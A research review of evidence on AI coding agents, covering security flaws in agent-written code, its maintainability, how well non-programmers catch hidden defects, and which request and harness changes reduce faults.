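Security has improved a great deal in 2026, so applications built with newer models may have fewer flaws than those in the audit. But 89 of the 156 Claude Fable 5.1 solutions that passed the functional tests still had the vulnerability, and a delegator who relied on those tests alone would have accepted all 89.

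Haynes gives an example from Vyper, a programming language, in which a program was secure only if it copied a list before recording the list's new length. With those two lines reversed, the program still passed every functional test, but an attacker could write data outside the list.

The scores are not exactly comparable, because Endor Labs leaves out some tasks with unreasonably strict tests and gives no credit for fixes that a model had memorised. Excluding memorised fixes lowers some models' scores considerably. Compagna reports that Claude Opus 5 would have scored 46.4% on security if memorised fixes had counted, ahead of the 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.1.

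These results do not show that agents write less secure code than people. The human programmers who first wrote these features all left a vulnerability in them, so they would score zero for security on the same tasks. Zhao and colleagues chose the tasks because of those vulnerabilities, so the failure rates are too high to apply to ordinary programming, where many requests involve no comparable risk.

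*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of software, with 450 tasks in seven programming languages based on 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions never mentioned security. Six agents produced working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and was secure in 25.1% of tasks. The researchers favoured complicated cases, so this score, too, is for hard problems.

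In one task, Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a service that imports uploaded files. It wrote 33 checks of its own, found and fixed a problem with damaged files, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But it failed all four security tests because its code let an uploaded file choose which pieces of the program to run. Two other models used a safer way of reading the same files and passed all the tests. A user who imported normal files would have noticed no difference between their versions and Kimi-K3's.

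Success depended heavily on the kind of flaw. The table combines all six models:

| What the code had to get right | Working and secure |
|---|---|
| Keeping within the memory it is allowed to use | 34.3% |
| Handling file names and locations safely | 24.3% |
| Not treating outside text as instructions | 23.9% |
| Restricting who may do what | 18.3% |
| Refusing to fetch forbidden web addresses | 2.4% |
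| Not revealing private information | 0.7% |

Wu, Ge and colleagues point out that careful programmers routinely include the first kind of protection. The protections at the bottom depend on decisions that the instructions never state, such as which details a page may reveal. The bicycle shop's owner knows that customers should not see one another's phone numbers, but she may never say so because it seems too obvious.

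A smaller test gave similar results. According to SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested*, the company Tenzai had five agents each build the same three applications and found 69 vulnerabilities across the 15 applications. None had an exploitable flaw of either of the two best-known injection types, which is evidence that agents have learned some standard protections. However, all five agents built a feature that attackers could use to make the site fetch any web address. Four of the five also let shoppers order a negative number of items, because nobody had told them that the quantity must be positive.

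The audit, by contrast, found injection flaws in more than half of the applications it examined. The Tenzai sample is small, and its applications may have been simpler or built with newer models. The two results don't establish how common injection flaws are in recent work.

### What changes when the user asks for security

If many flaws come from unstated rules, stating some rules should help. Wu, Ge and colleagues added one sentence to every task, asking for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. That share rose by 16 to 17 percentage points for two other models, but by only one point for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The added sentence did little for the two kinds of protection at the bottom of the table, probably because it doesn't specify what is private or which addresses are forbidden.

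Zhao and colleagues had less success with an older model, Claude 4 Sonnet. Their standard instructions already included a general reminder about security. When they also told the model exactly which type of vulnerability to avoid, its score rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%, and slightly fewer of its solutions worked.

*Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (Andročec, 2026) tested a longer request for security on whole applications. Claude Opus 4.8 built six web applications, including a blog, a shop and a file-upload service, twice each. The two prompts for each application were identical except that one ended with a list of security requirements. The list was the same for all six applications and contained no hints about the likely flaws in any of them.

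| Confirmed findings | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| All | 51 | 24 |
| Critical | 2 | 0 |
| High | 11 | 0 |

The version with the list had fewer findings in all six pairs. Both versions had the functions the prompt described, so an owner who tried them side by side would have had no obvious reason to prefer the safer one.

Andročec used automated scanners and manual tests, and only 12 of the 75 findings came from more than one method. The worst flaw was in a task-management service, which checked users' identities with a secret key written into its code. Anyone who knew the key could forge a login for any user. A manual test confirmed that this attack was possible, but none of the scanners revealed it. The most serious scanner warning was a false alarm. An owner who ran one scanner and found nothing serious would therefore have had little evidence that the application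 was safe.

The study is too small to show how much the list helps in general. The model built each version only once, and the audit's repeated runs show that chance can decide whether a flaw appears. Only one person judged the findings. Many of the less serious findings concerned deployment settings that Andročec deliberately kept the same in both versions, so they don't explain the difference between the versions, but they make the total number of findings a poor measure of danger.

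### Two incidents

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became popular in early 2026 while its database was open to anyone. Like many vibe-coded sites, it stored its data with a service called Supabase and included a Supabase key in the code sent to every visitor's browser. *Hacking Moltbook*, by Wiz, the security company that found the problem, explains that exposing the key is normally safe because the database is supposed to have row-level security, a set of rules about which entries each visitor may read or change. Moltbook had no such rules, so the key gave full access to the database.

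CPO Magazine reports that the database exposed 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and about 4,000 private messages. It also let outsiders change the site's data. The site's creator, Matt Schlicht, had said he "didn't write one line of code" for it, according to SecurityBrief Asia. Moltbook closed the gap within hours of hearing from Wiz. Until then, people had been using the site without any sign of a problem.

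A similar weakness affected sites built with Lovable. NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, states that in versions of Lovable up to 15 April 2025, inadequate row-level security let strangers read or change data on generated sites without logging in. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10.

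Lovable disputes the entry, arguing that customers accept responsibility for protecting their applications' data. That may make customers formally responsible, but a customer who has never heard of row-level security cannot know that she needs to check it.

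## Is accepted agent code harder to maintain?

Accepted agent code is probably somewhat harder to build on than human code, but the difference is modest in established projects, and some studies find none. Hardly anyone has studied the difference in applications that nobody reviewed.

Delegators usually learn about maintainability last, because they find out how easy the code is to change only when they need it changed. The owner of the booking site may not need a change until she hires a second mechanic in spring, and by then she may have accepted months of other work built on the same code.

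Researchers therefore use several indirect measures of maintainability instead of waiting. Some calculate complexity scores, for example by counting the routes a program can take through a function. Others test whether the next task succeeds, or count how soon people change accepted code and how often they undo it. Counts of later changes are hard to interpret, because people may leave code alone when it is good, when nobody uses it or when they are afraid to change it.

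### An agent's next task on agent code and on human code

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* measured success on the next task with a method called CodeThread. CodeThread starts from a benchmark task in a real project, such as a bug report with tests that a correct fix must pass.

1. The researchers removed the contents of the functions that the task concerned, leaving their names and inputs.
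2. A language model described what the missing code should do, and an agent wrote it again from that description.
3. The researchers kept the agent's version only if it passed the tests of existing behaviour and had not already solved the original task.
4. The same model then attempted the original task twice, once on its own version and once on the human version.

The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, when agents built on agent code instead of human code. It covers only tasks for which all four models had a usable first step.

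| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Agents did worse on agent code than on human code in 12 of the 16 comparisons, better in three and equally well in one. The largest drop, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, was from 45.2% to 32.0%. The results for the two small benchmarks mean little, since a single task accounts for 6.2 percentage points on FeatBench and 3.1 on SWE-Bench Multilingual. Across all usable runs, including those on tasks that not every model shared, agents succeeded in about 53% of runs on human code and 48% on agent code.

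The outcome differed between the two versions in 454 cases, and the human version led to success in 64.3% of them. If authorship made no difference, that share should be close to half. However, each combination ran only once, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

The researchers then looked for properties of the code that predicted which version would lead to success. The length and complexity of the code from the first step did not predict this. Changes the agent had made to how a function handled unsuitable input or errors were a better predictor. When the agent had made such a change, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high.

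On the booking site, for example, a function that looks up a mechanic's calendar might stop with an error if the mechanic doesn't exist. An agent's rewrite might return an empty calendar instead. Both versions work while the shop has one mechanic. If a later change misspells the second mechanic's name, the first version gives an error that someone can fix, while the rewrite offers customers every slot in the day.

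These differences explain only part of the gap. The researchers used an AI judge to examine 262 cases in which only the human version led to success and the agent's version differed in more than style. The judge attributed the failure to that difference in 20.6% of the cases and considered the two unrelated in 74.4%.

The tests may also favour human code, because they came from projects that contained the human version. A test that checks for a particular error will fail if the agent's code handles the problem differently, even if that code is no harder to extend. Such compatibility matters more in an established project, where other code relies on the old behaviour, than in a new application with no human original to match.

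### What an experienced reader noticed

*Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent* (Doernenburg, 2026) describes a programmer's close reading of one agent-built feature. The feature let CCMenu, a Mac application that displays the status of software builds, support the code-hosting service GitLab. CCMenu can contact code-hosting services with or without an access token, which works like a password, so its existing code marks the token as optional.

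The agent, which ran Claude Sonnet 3.5, wrote the new functions so that they required a token. The program then failed to compile, because the code calling them might not have one. When Doernenburg pasted in the error message, the agent changed the code to pass an empty string whenever the token was missing. That worked, but the application now had a second way to represent a missing token, and every call to these functions would need the same workaround. The proper fix was to make the token optional by adding one question mark to each function's definition.

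Agents also proposed a cache that the application did not need, and they repeated the logic for building web addresses in several places instead of using existing functions. Some copies lacked options that those functions had. The feature worked, so a vibe coder who tried it would have had no reason to object.

The newer Sonnet 4.5 produced better code that needed less rework, though Doernenburg still did not consider it high quality. Doernenburg calls the account an anecdote. It shows the kinds of faults that running a program doesn't reveal, but not how common they are.

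### People extending AI-assisted code by hand

A controlled experiment with human developers found no such disadvantage. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, recruited 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application, with or without AI assistance. The researchers then randomly assigned these solutions to different developers, 75 of whom finished extending them without AI.

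Developers took a median of 136 minutes to extend AI-assisted code and 173 minutes to extend code written without AI. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with AI-assisted code, so the experiment does not rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The quality of the extended code did not differ significantly either.

These results are reassuring about code that professionals write with AI help, but they are weaker evidence about delegation. The experiment took place in late 2024, mostly with GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, and Borg and colleagues saw no one hand the whole task to an autonomous agent. The first group of developers also chose what went into the code, whereas a vibe coder accepts whatever the agent returns.

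Code volume did differ in the experiment. Four people with AI added more than 2,000 lines each, while nobody without it added more than 660. One submission had 10,788 new lines, about 90% of them comments, tests and a large library, and still received the second-highest quality score of the first phase. The score averages quality across files, so having more code to maintain does not in itself lower it.

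A person's ability to extend code also depends on whether the code already works. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, agent users were better than chatbot users at extending their own code without the agent, but they were worse once the researchers accounted for how accurate the original code was.

### Accepted agent code in public projects

The most favourable field evidence comes from *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026), a study of 37,623 pull requests opened between December 2024 and July 2025. Five agents wrote 33,596 of them and people wrote the rest. All came from public GitHub projects with more than 100 stars, which users give to projects they like. Kraishan followed the merged changes for 90 days.

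| Author | Share of pull requests merged | Merged changes reversed within 90 days | Median size in lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 6.1% | 63 |
| Claude Code | 59% | 10.5% | 495 |
| Cursor | 65% | 11.4% | 96 |
| People | 76% | 11.5% | 52 |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 12.5% | 76 |
| Devin | 54% | 14.5% | 61 |

Only Codex and Devin differed significantly from people. Agents' pull requests were also less likely than people's to contain a security smell (2.9% against 4.6%), mainly because fewer had passwords written into the code or ran text as program code. Claude Code was an exception at 9.5%, perhaps because its pull requests were much larger.

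No agent's pull requests needed more follow-up work per line than people's did. Kraishan measured this by counting later commits (saved sets of changes) to the file that each pull request had changed most, then dividing by the number of lines in the pull request. This division gives large pull requests lower rates. For example, two later commits amount to 4 per 100 lines after a 50-line change, but 0.4 after a 500-line change. Claude Code's pull requests had the lowest rate per line, but the difference from people's in the number of later commits was negligible before dividing by lines.

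The reversal rates are also less certain than they look. Kraishan identified reversals from the messages of later commits to the same file, which misses rewrites that the messages don't mention and could count the reversal of a different change. The comparison with people mixes different projects. At least 8,000 of the 17,756 Codex changes came from projects with no human pull requests in the sample, so the low reversal rate for Codex may partly reflect the projects where people used it.

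In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) used the same source of pull requests but reached a result less favourable to agents. They looked for later pull requests that repaired a specific fault in a merged change. People checked a sample of the possible fixes, and an AI judge that agreed well with them checked the rest. Within 30 days, 3.68% of agents' merged changes had a confirmed fix, compared with 2.34% of people's. In projects with both kinds of change, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

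Agents' accepted work therefore needed repair more often, but more than 95% of it had no confirmed fix in the first month. In the full set of agent changes, 22.9% were followed by a fix that touched the same file, but checking each fix showed that only 4.5% were followed by one that repaired the change itself. Kraishan's reversals were not checked this way.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked individual lines of code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Overall, later commits changed or removed agents' lines at about the same rate as people's (1.11 times, interval 0.85 to 1.45). But changes meant to correct something were 1.49 times as frequent in agents' lines (1.05 to 2.12). After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. A security scanner also gave 1.51 times as many serious warnings per line for agents'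 commits, whereas Kraishan had found fewer smells in agents' work.

### How the method of counting changes the answer

These disagreements come partly from choices of method, such as how to weight the data. With each pull request weighted equally, *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) found that later commits changed agents' lines about 17% more slowly than people's in the same projects. When each line was weighted equally instead, the difference was not statistically significant.

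The paper explains why with an invented project of 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later. The other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody changes. The share of code that changed is 91% when counted by line but only 1% when counted by pull request.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab's follow-up, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), reports 88 analyses of the same code, 44 for Devin and 44 for four other agents combined. The four agents' code lasted longer than human code in 24 analyses and less long in one, with no significant difference in the rest. Devin's code did not differ significantly from human code in 40 analyses, but the sample was small. In comparisons within the same projects, Devin's code would have had to change about three times as fast as human code, or a third as fast, for the difference to be detectable.

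Rahman and colleagues also applied other researchers' methods to their own data. No agent differed significantly from people on Kraishan's measure of follow-up work once they accounted for differences between projects. With Xia and Miller's method, agents' code needed 0.68 times as much corrective work as people's when keywords identified the corrections and 1.37 times as much when an AI model did, but neither difference was statistically significant. The original study used more recent code, so its figure of 1.49 could still be right, but it needs confirmation.

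### Projects before and after they adopted agents

Studies that follow individual changes can miss gradual effects on the whole project. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. Adopters added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but this gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automated code checks rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both stayed high. The paper's statistical models linked these increases to slower development later, which may have offset some of the early gain.

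Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, applied a similar method to projects that began accepting pull requests from autonomous agents.

| Average change after adoption | Agents were the first AI tool (401 projects) | Project already used an AI code editor (117 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines added per month | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
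| Warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +35% | +43% |

Projects that already used AI became more complex after adopting agents, without a lasting gain in speed. However, their complexity was already unusually high two months before adoption, so agents can't have caused all of the increase. Agarwal and colleagues call such differences before adoption concerning.

It is also unclear how much the added complexity matters. A growing project gains complexity and warnings because it has more code, although He and colleagues still found higher complexity after accounting for the pace of development. In the CodeThread experiment, complexity did not predict whether the next task would succeed, but the experiment compared versions of a few functions, and complexity may do more harm when it builds up across a whole project.

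### Reconciling the evidence

The favourable results come mostly from code that someone had a chance to reject, and vibe-coded applications don't go through that selection. Projects in Kraishan's sample merged only 43% of Copilot's pull requests, and the follow-up covered only those. In METR's study, maintainers rejected some changes for poor code quality even though they had passed every test.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests in public projects had no recorded human review. Xia and Miller compared the rates at which lines written by agents and by people were changed. The ratio of the agents' rate to the people's rate was about 6% higher for every additional 10 percentage points of pull requests that a project merged without review. The result was barely statistically significant, and projects that skip reviews may differ in other ways.

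One audit found a vulnerability in 91% of vibe-coded applications, whereas only 2.9% of agents' pull requests had a security smell. Size explains some of the gap, because an application contains the equivalent of many pull requests. If an application were built from 100 pull requests, each with an independent 2.9% chance of containing a smell, it would have a 95% chance of containing at least one.

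The two studies also looked for different things. Kraishan searched added lines for text patterns, such as a password written into the code. That method can't find a missing permission check, like the one that exposed customers' phone numbers on the booking site, because there is no text to match. Missing and faulty access checks were the most common vulnerabilities in the audit. Agents may well write fewer passwords into code than people do and still leave out many access checks.

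Task selection may also make agents look better than they are, because developers who know a project can give an agent the small, well-defined jobs and keep the awkward ones. Kraishan could not separate this effect from the quality of the agents' work. The shop owner has no developer to take the awkward jobs, so the agent also handles the login page and the rules for cancelled bookings.

Most of this evidence concerns older agents. The pull requests that Kraishan, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, and Rahman and colleagues studied all date from before August 2025. Newer models may well write more maintainable code, as Doernenburg's experience suggests. But building on their own work is still hard for them, and it was hard even for Claude Opus 5.5 in the multi-stage experiment by Wang and colleagues. That experiment didn't include human code for comparison, so it can't show whether the gap between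 agents and people has narrowed.

The follow-up periods are also short, from 30 days to about a year. A month is long enough to catch many ordinary bugs (half of the fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found within 30 days arrived in the first week), but too short to expose a design that causes trouble only when requirements change. If the agent built the booking site around a single calendar, the code could go 90 days without a correction or a reversal and still need a rewrite when the second mechanic starts.

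## What do people without programming knowledge miss?

People who can't program probably miss more hidden defects than programmers do, but few studies have tested them. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, where everyone knew some Python, beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, while advanced programmers resolved 57%. People with no programming knowledge are unlikely to do better than those beginners, except perhaps when a defect concerns their own line of work.

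### Three gaps in a delegator's knowledge

A delegator may miss a fault because she doesn't know that a requirement exists, doesn't know how to test it, or sees the failure but doesn't recognise it. Small web applications provide examples of all three. In *FlowCheck*, Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Lovable each build four applications and then change them in three further steps. They compared the results with expectations they had written in advance and found 23 distinct failures.

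One application was a scheduler for workshop speakers. In Lovable's version, the speakers and the schedule disappeared when the user reloaded the page, although the request contained the phrase "my speaker list". A programmer knows that displaying a list and storing it are separate jobs. Someone who doesn't know this has no reason to ask for storage. She will notice the loss the next time she opens the page, but she may never notice that the agent ignored an unstated security rule.

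The scheduler also had a rule that a speaker could occupy only one slot. When a later request allowed several speakers in the same slot, all three systems dropped the earlier rule. The user knows the rule because she asked for it, but to catch the fault she would have to test the rule again after a seemingly unrelated change. Programmers often automate such repeat tests, but a vibe coder is likely to try only the new feature.

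Vir and colleagues use an online shop to illustrate an unrecognised failure. A customer enters a discount code and the page displays "Discount applied!", but the total to pay stays the same. The evidence is on the screen, but someone who has just read that message may not compare the totals.

Programmers have these gaps too. Participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues had every requirement in writing, yet they failed to run relevant checks far more often than they misread the results. Vibe coders seldom have a complete list of requirements, so they also have to think of the missing ones.

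Programmers usually check code with unit tests, short programs that each test one piece of it. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that unit tests can be a poor fit for non-technical users, because they may rely on plain-language explanations and results they can see.

### How each group says it checks

*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders in February 2026. A third were non-developers with no programming training, a third novices and a third professional developers. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the table gives the median for each group.

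| Statement | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI code looks correct but hides deeper problems | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| I test or review the code carefully before using it | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I usually run the code once to see if it works | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After an error, I prompt again instead of debugging by hand | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| I sometimes give up because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

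Only the last two rows show statistically significant differences. In both, non-developers differ from professionals, and in the last row they also differ from novices. Non-developers are about as aware as professionals that AI code can hide problems, but less able to do anything about them, which Fawzy and colleagues call a "perception–action gap". About 45% of professionals said they always checked code before using it, while the only people who reported never checking were non-developers.

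These answers are self-reported, and the groups may mean different things by careful testing. A professional who read the code and a non-developer who clicked through every page could both agree that they tested it carefully. The questions about awareness were also general, so someone could agree that AI code hides problems without knowing that a missing permission check is one of them.

The differences between groups disappeared once Fawzy and colleagues accounted for how long people had been vibe coding, how many hours a week they spent on it and how much they coded without AI. Programming knowledge could still matter, because people acquire it largely by coding. People who coded more without AI checked AI-generated code more often and were less inclined to prompt again after an error.

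Other surveys also find only modest differences in how people check. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, more experienced respondents read AI code more carefully, but the correlation was only 0.27. Overall, 73.3% of respondents ran the code and looked at its output, while 25.0% thoroughly read every line first. Among the scientists O'Brien and colleagues studied, the choice of checks hardly varied with programming experience. Experience may therefore affect what people find with their checks more than which checks they choose. This would fit the large gap between beginners and advanced programmers in finding silent defects.

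### What people understand of code an agent wrote

*(Im)Paired Programming* (July 2026) tested how well people understand code that an agent wrote for them. The 54 participants were computer science students with about five years of coding experience on average. Each built a web version of noughts and crosses with a five-by-five board, in which players place two symbols per turn. Half of the participants, chosen at random, had an agent that edited their files directly. The other half had a chatbot that gave only syntax help and short generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

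Students could read the game's requirements but not the 15 rules the researchers used to score it. After handing in the game, they answered 12 questions about their own code. They then had 20 minutes for a second task, which few had expected. They had to add a new way of winning, coloured symbols and a reset button, this time with only the chatbot to help.

The agent's users finished the first task faster and more accurately than the chatbot's users. People who had done better on an initial programming quiz built more accurate games with the chatbot, but quiz scores made no detectable difference with the agent. A teacher or employer who saw only the agent users' finished games could not have told the stronger programmers from the weaker ones.

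Understanding did depend on skill in both groups, and agent users understood their code less well.

| Question type | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which names and elements appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent pieces of code is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece of code changed? | 74% | 75% |

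Guessing would score 50% in the second row, so agent users barely recognised their own code. But they did as well as chatbot users at predicting the effect of a change. They may have learned how the game behaved without learning how the code produced that behaviour, or these questions may have been too easy to reveal a difference between the groups.

In the second task, agent users started with better code but understood it less. The researchers estimated that the better code raised their scores by about 18 percentage points and the weaker understanding lowered them by about 20. The overall difference between the groups was small and not statistically significant. The estimate for understanding is less certain, because students who understood their code better may also have differed in other ways.

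Students' understanding was linked to how they used the agent. The six who let edits through by sending the next prompt averaged 62% on the questions, while the seven who accepted changes file by file averaged 78%. The second group had also done better on the initial quiz, and both groups were very small.

Students recognised that they understood less after using the agent, but still preferred it. Even those who had used the chatbot rated the agent 3.9 out of 5 as a choice for new tasks, and the chatbot only 2.7. One agent user said, "I didn't have to think at all." Others saw no need to review changes because they could preview the website.

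Participants' ratings of their own understanding were fairly accurate and accounted for about a third of the variation in their scores on the questions. Their ratings of how easily they could extend their code accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how well they did so. This is evidence against the claim that people generally can't judge themselves. Some of the correlation may come from the difference between the groups, since agent users knew they hadn't written the code and did score lower.

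People can also know that they don't understand some code without knowing whether it works. The shop owner may be right that she understands none of her site's code, but that is true of every job she delegates, so it doesn't help her decide which one to send back.

The students also had the advantage of written requirements, which many delegators lack. At some point, 25 of the 27 agent users copied them into a prompt. Programming knowledge seems to matter more when people have to put the requirements into words themselves. Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, showed 100 students sample applications and asked them to recreate these by describing them to an AI. They could try out the result and ask for changes, but never saw any code.

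Students who scored higher on a computer science test produced better applications (a correlation of 0.39), and so did better writers (0.29). The link with computer science remained after the researchers accounted for general reasoning ability. Knowing how software works may help people notice and describe what an application has to do, even if they never read its code. But the test scores accounted for only about 15% of the variation in quality, so many students must have done well without high scores.

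### Untrained builders before AI

Office workers without training were building software, in the form of spreadsheets, long before AI could write it. Panko (2000), in *Spreadsheet Errors*, reviewed audits of spreadsheets that organisations used. The most recent audits, which generally used better methods, found errors in 91% of 54 spreadsheets, and most of these audits counted only substantial errors.

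People who make spreadsheets tend to underestimate how likely their work is to contain errors. In *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (Panko, 2003), students built a two-year income statement from a written description and then estimated the chance that they had made an error. Those who worked alone estimated 18% on average, but 86% of them had made an error. When Panko showed one class these results and asked who thought their own spreadsheet was correct, well over half raised their hands. Groups of three made errors in 27% of their spreadsheets and estimated 13% on average.

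Even experienced developers can miss their own errors. In a 1987 study that Panko describes, nine highly experienced spreadsheet developers built three spreadsheets each. They were "quite confident" in their work, but 63% of the spreadsheets contained errors, and every developer made at least one. Panko attributes this misplaced confidence to a lack of feedback. Expert bridge players judge their own chances well because they learn the outcome of every hand and analyse it. Blackjack dealers see just as many hands but have no reason to analyse them, and they judge no better than anyone else. Spreadsheet users rarely tested their work, so they seldom learned how often they were wrong.

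Many people checked whether a spreadsheet's totals seemed reasonable, a popular method that Panko considers ineffective. People who find a few errors this way conclude that they are good at finding them, and those who find none assume the spreadsheet is correct. Even people who inspected a spreadsheet cell by cell found only about half the errors, and they were far worse at noticing omissions.

Some of these errors were silent defects. For example, a user might type a number over a formula without realising the formula was there. The results would be correct until someone next changed the figures. A survey at an Australian mining company found this fault in about 30% of its spreadsheets.

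The students' overconfidence is relevant to AI, but their error rates are much less so, because a current agent would probably get the income statement right. The students couldn't tell whether their result was correct even though they had chosen every formula themselves, and a vibe coder hasn't even seen the code. Telling students beforehand how many others had made errors on the same task helped only modestly.

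### How little direct evidence there is

Most experiments on delegation use students or developers, because they are easier to recruit and can do the tasks. The survey by Fawzy and colleagues includes 54 non-developers but doesn't measure how well they check the AI's work. Feldman and Anderson studied how non-expert programmers work with AI, but according to Virk and Liu, the researchers judged the code for the participants, so the study may not show how well non-experts judge it themselves.

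Virk and Liu's study is one of the few that test whether non-programmers can find faults. Ten marketing and sales professionals with no professional experience of programming or data science judged eight AI analyses of a television maker's sales. They saw a plain-language account of each analysis but not the code. The researchers had corrected these accounts where necessary, which made them more reliable than agents' summaries usually are.

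They found many real flaws, including technical ones, though some of their objections were mistaken. They didn't catch any one flaw consistently, and each of the ten missed flaws that could have led to bad decisions. Like the people who inspected spreadsheets, they were better at noticing a wrong step than a missing one. For example, when the AI created new variables to help predict sales, nobody pointed out any it should have added.

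In a second study, 18 other professionals saw the explanations laid out as separate steps. Eight of nine noticed that the AI had tried only one price instead of a range, compared with five of ten in the first study. When the researchers also listed alternatives to each step, only four of nine noticed. The samples are too small to show that the layout caused the improvement, but the results suggest that non-programmers can recognise some faults if the relevant step is easy to see.

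In one favourable case, described in *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026), a woman with no software experience built an application for managing school trips. She wrote a specification, tested the result and had the AI correct its mistakes, some of them significant. One success shows that a non-programmer can do this, but not how often others would succeed or what faults might remain.

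Anthropic's *Economic Research* covers far more people. On coding tasks, users in every major occupation succeeded at nearly the same rate as software engineers. Success meant that the person achieved what she set out to do, with evidence such as passing tests or saved work. The booking site would probably count as a success even if it exposed customers' phone numbers. People also choose their own tasks, and an accountant may ask for something simpler than an engineer would. The result is good evidence that non-programmers get working software, but weak evidence about faults they can't see.

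### Can experts in other fields catch what programmers miss?

A person who can't program may know things about the task that a programmer doesn't. The shop owner knows that a puncture takes 20 minutes to repair and a full overhaul takes most of a day. A programmer might accept a calendar that allows the same amount of time for both jobs, but the owner would probably spot the mistake as soon as she saw a day's bookings.

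AI reviewers can miss mistakes that take specialist knowledge to recognise. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested them on code with such mistakes. One function estimated interest rates between known values without using the standard bond-market method. In all five runs of one experiment, the reviewer raised an unrelated concern about sorting and declared the function correct. A bond specialist might have caught the error, though the study tested only AI. In an earlier attempt, comments in the code stated the specialist conventions, so the AI reviewer could find the mistakes by comparing the two. Experts may therefore help as much by writing down what they know as by inspecting the result.

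But people with relevant expertise don't always use it. Most of the marketing professionals in Virk and Liu's study didn't object when the AI explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays or seasons, although seasonal demand is basic knowledge in their field. In *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025), most of the scientists interviewed were confident that they could check AI-written code, but records of their work included several cases where they had not succeeded. Some judged whether code was right by reading the AI's explanation of it, which could contain the same mistakes as the code.

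*AI‐assisted software development for brachytherapy seed inventory management* describes how medical physicists at one institution used AI to build software that tracks radioactive seeds for cancer treatment. A physicist oversaw every stage, and colleagues with minimal coding experience could later modify the program. But *The VIBE-HI framework* warns that clinicians who publish vibe-coded tools may be unable to explain them or foresee how they will fail.

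Experts may do better at comparing a result with something they already know than at finding the error in a description of a method. Some of Virk and Liu's participants asked for results they could compare in this way, preferring graphs and concrete figures to statistical measures. The shop owner is more likely to notice a one-hour overhaul on Tuesday's calendar than in a paragraph about how the site assigns slots.

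## Which checks help a delegator who does not read code?

Delegators who don't read code can still reduce faults, mainly by telling the agent more before it starts. In experiments, asking for production-ready work, adding security instructions to the harness and writing out detailed rules each cut faults by about half. It also makes sense for delegators to design their own tests, though nobody seems to have measured how well this works for non-programmers. Tools that show people more evidence about the work have made them more confident, but there is no good evidence that these tools make their judgments more accurate.

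### Changing the request, the model or the harness

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* reports a replay experiment in which agents rebuilt functions from 70 projects where a vulnerability had once appeared. It compared eight set-ups. The baseline was a mid-range model, GPT-5.6 Terra, with its default harness and a short request of the kind a non-expert might write. The other seven each changed one thing. Each set-up ran three times per project, for 210 runs per set-up and 1,680 in all. No request mentioned the original flaw, and the researchers judged by hand whether it or a similar one had returned.

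| Change from the baseline | Runs in which the flaw returned |
|---|---|
| None | 54 (25.7%) |
| Request said the code should be "ready for production" | 23 (11.0%) |
| Harness included security-hardening instructions | 25 (11.9%) |
| Request asked for well-structured code | 48 (22.9%) |
| Request told the agent to review its changes | 50 (23.8%) |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 55 (26.2%) |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 83 (39.5%) |
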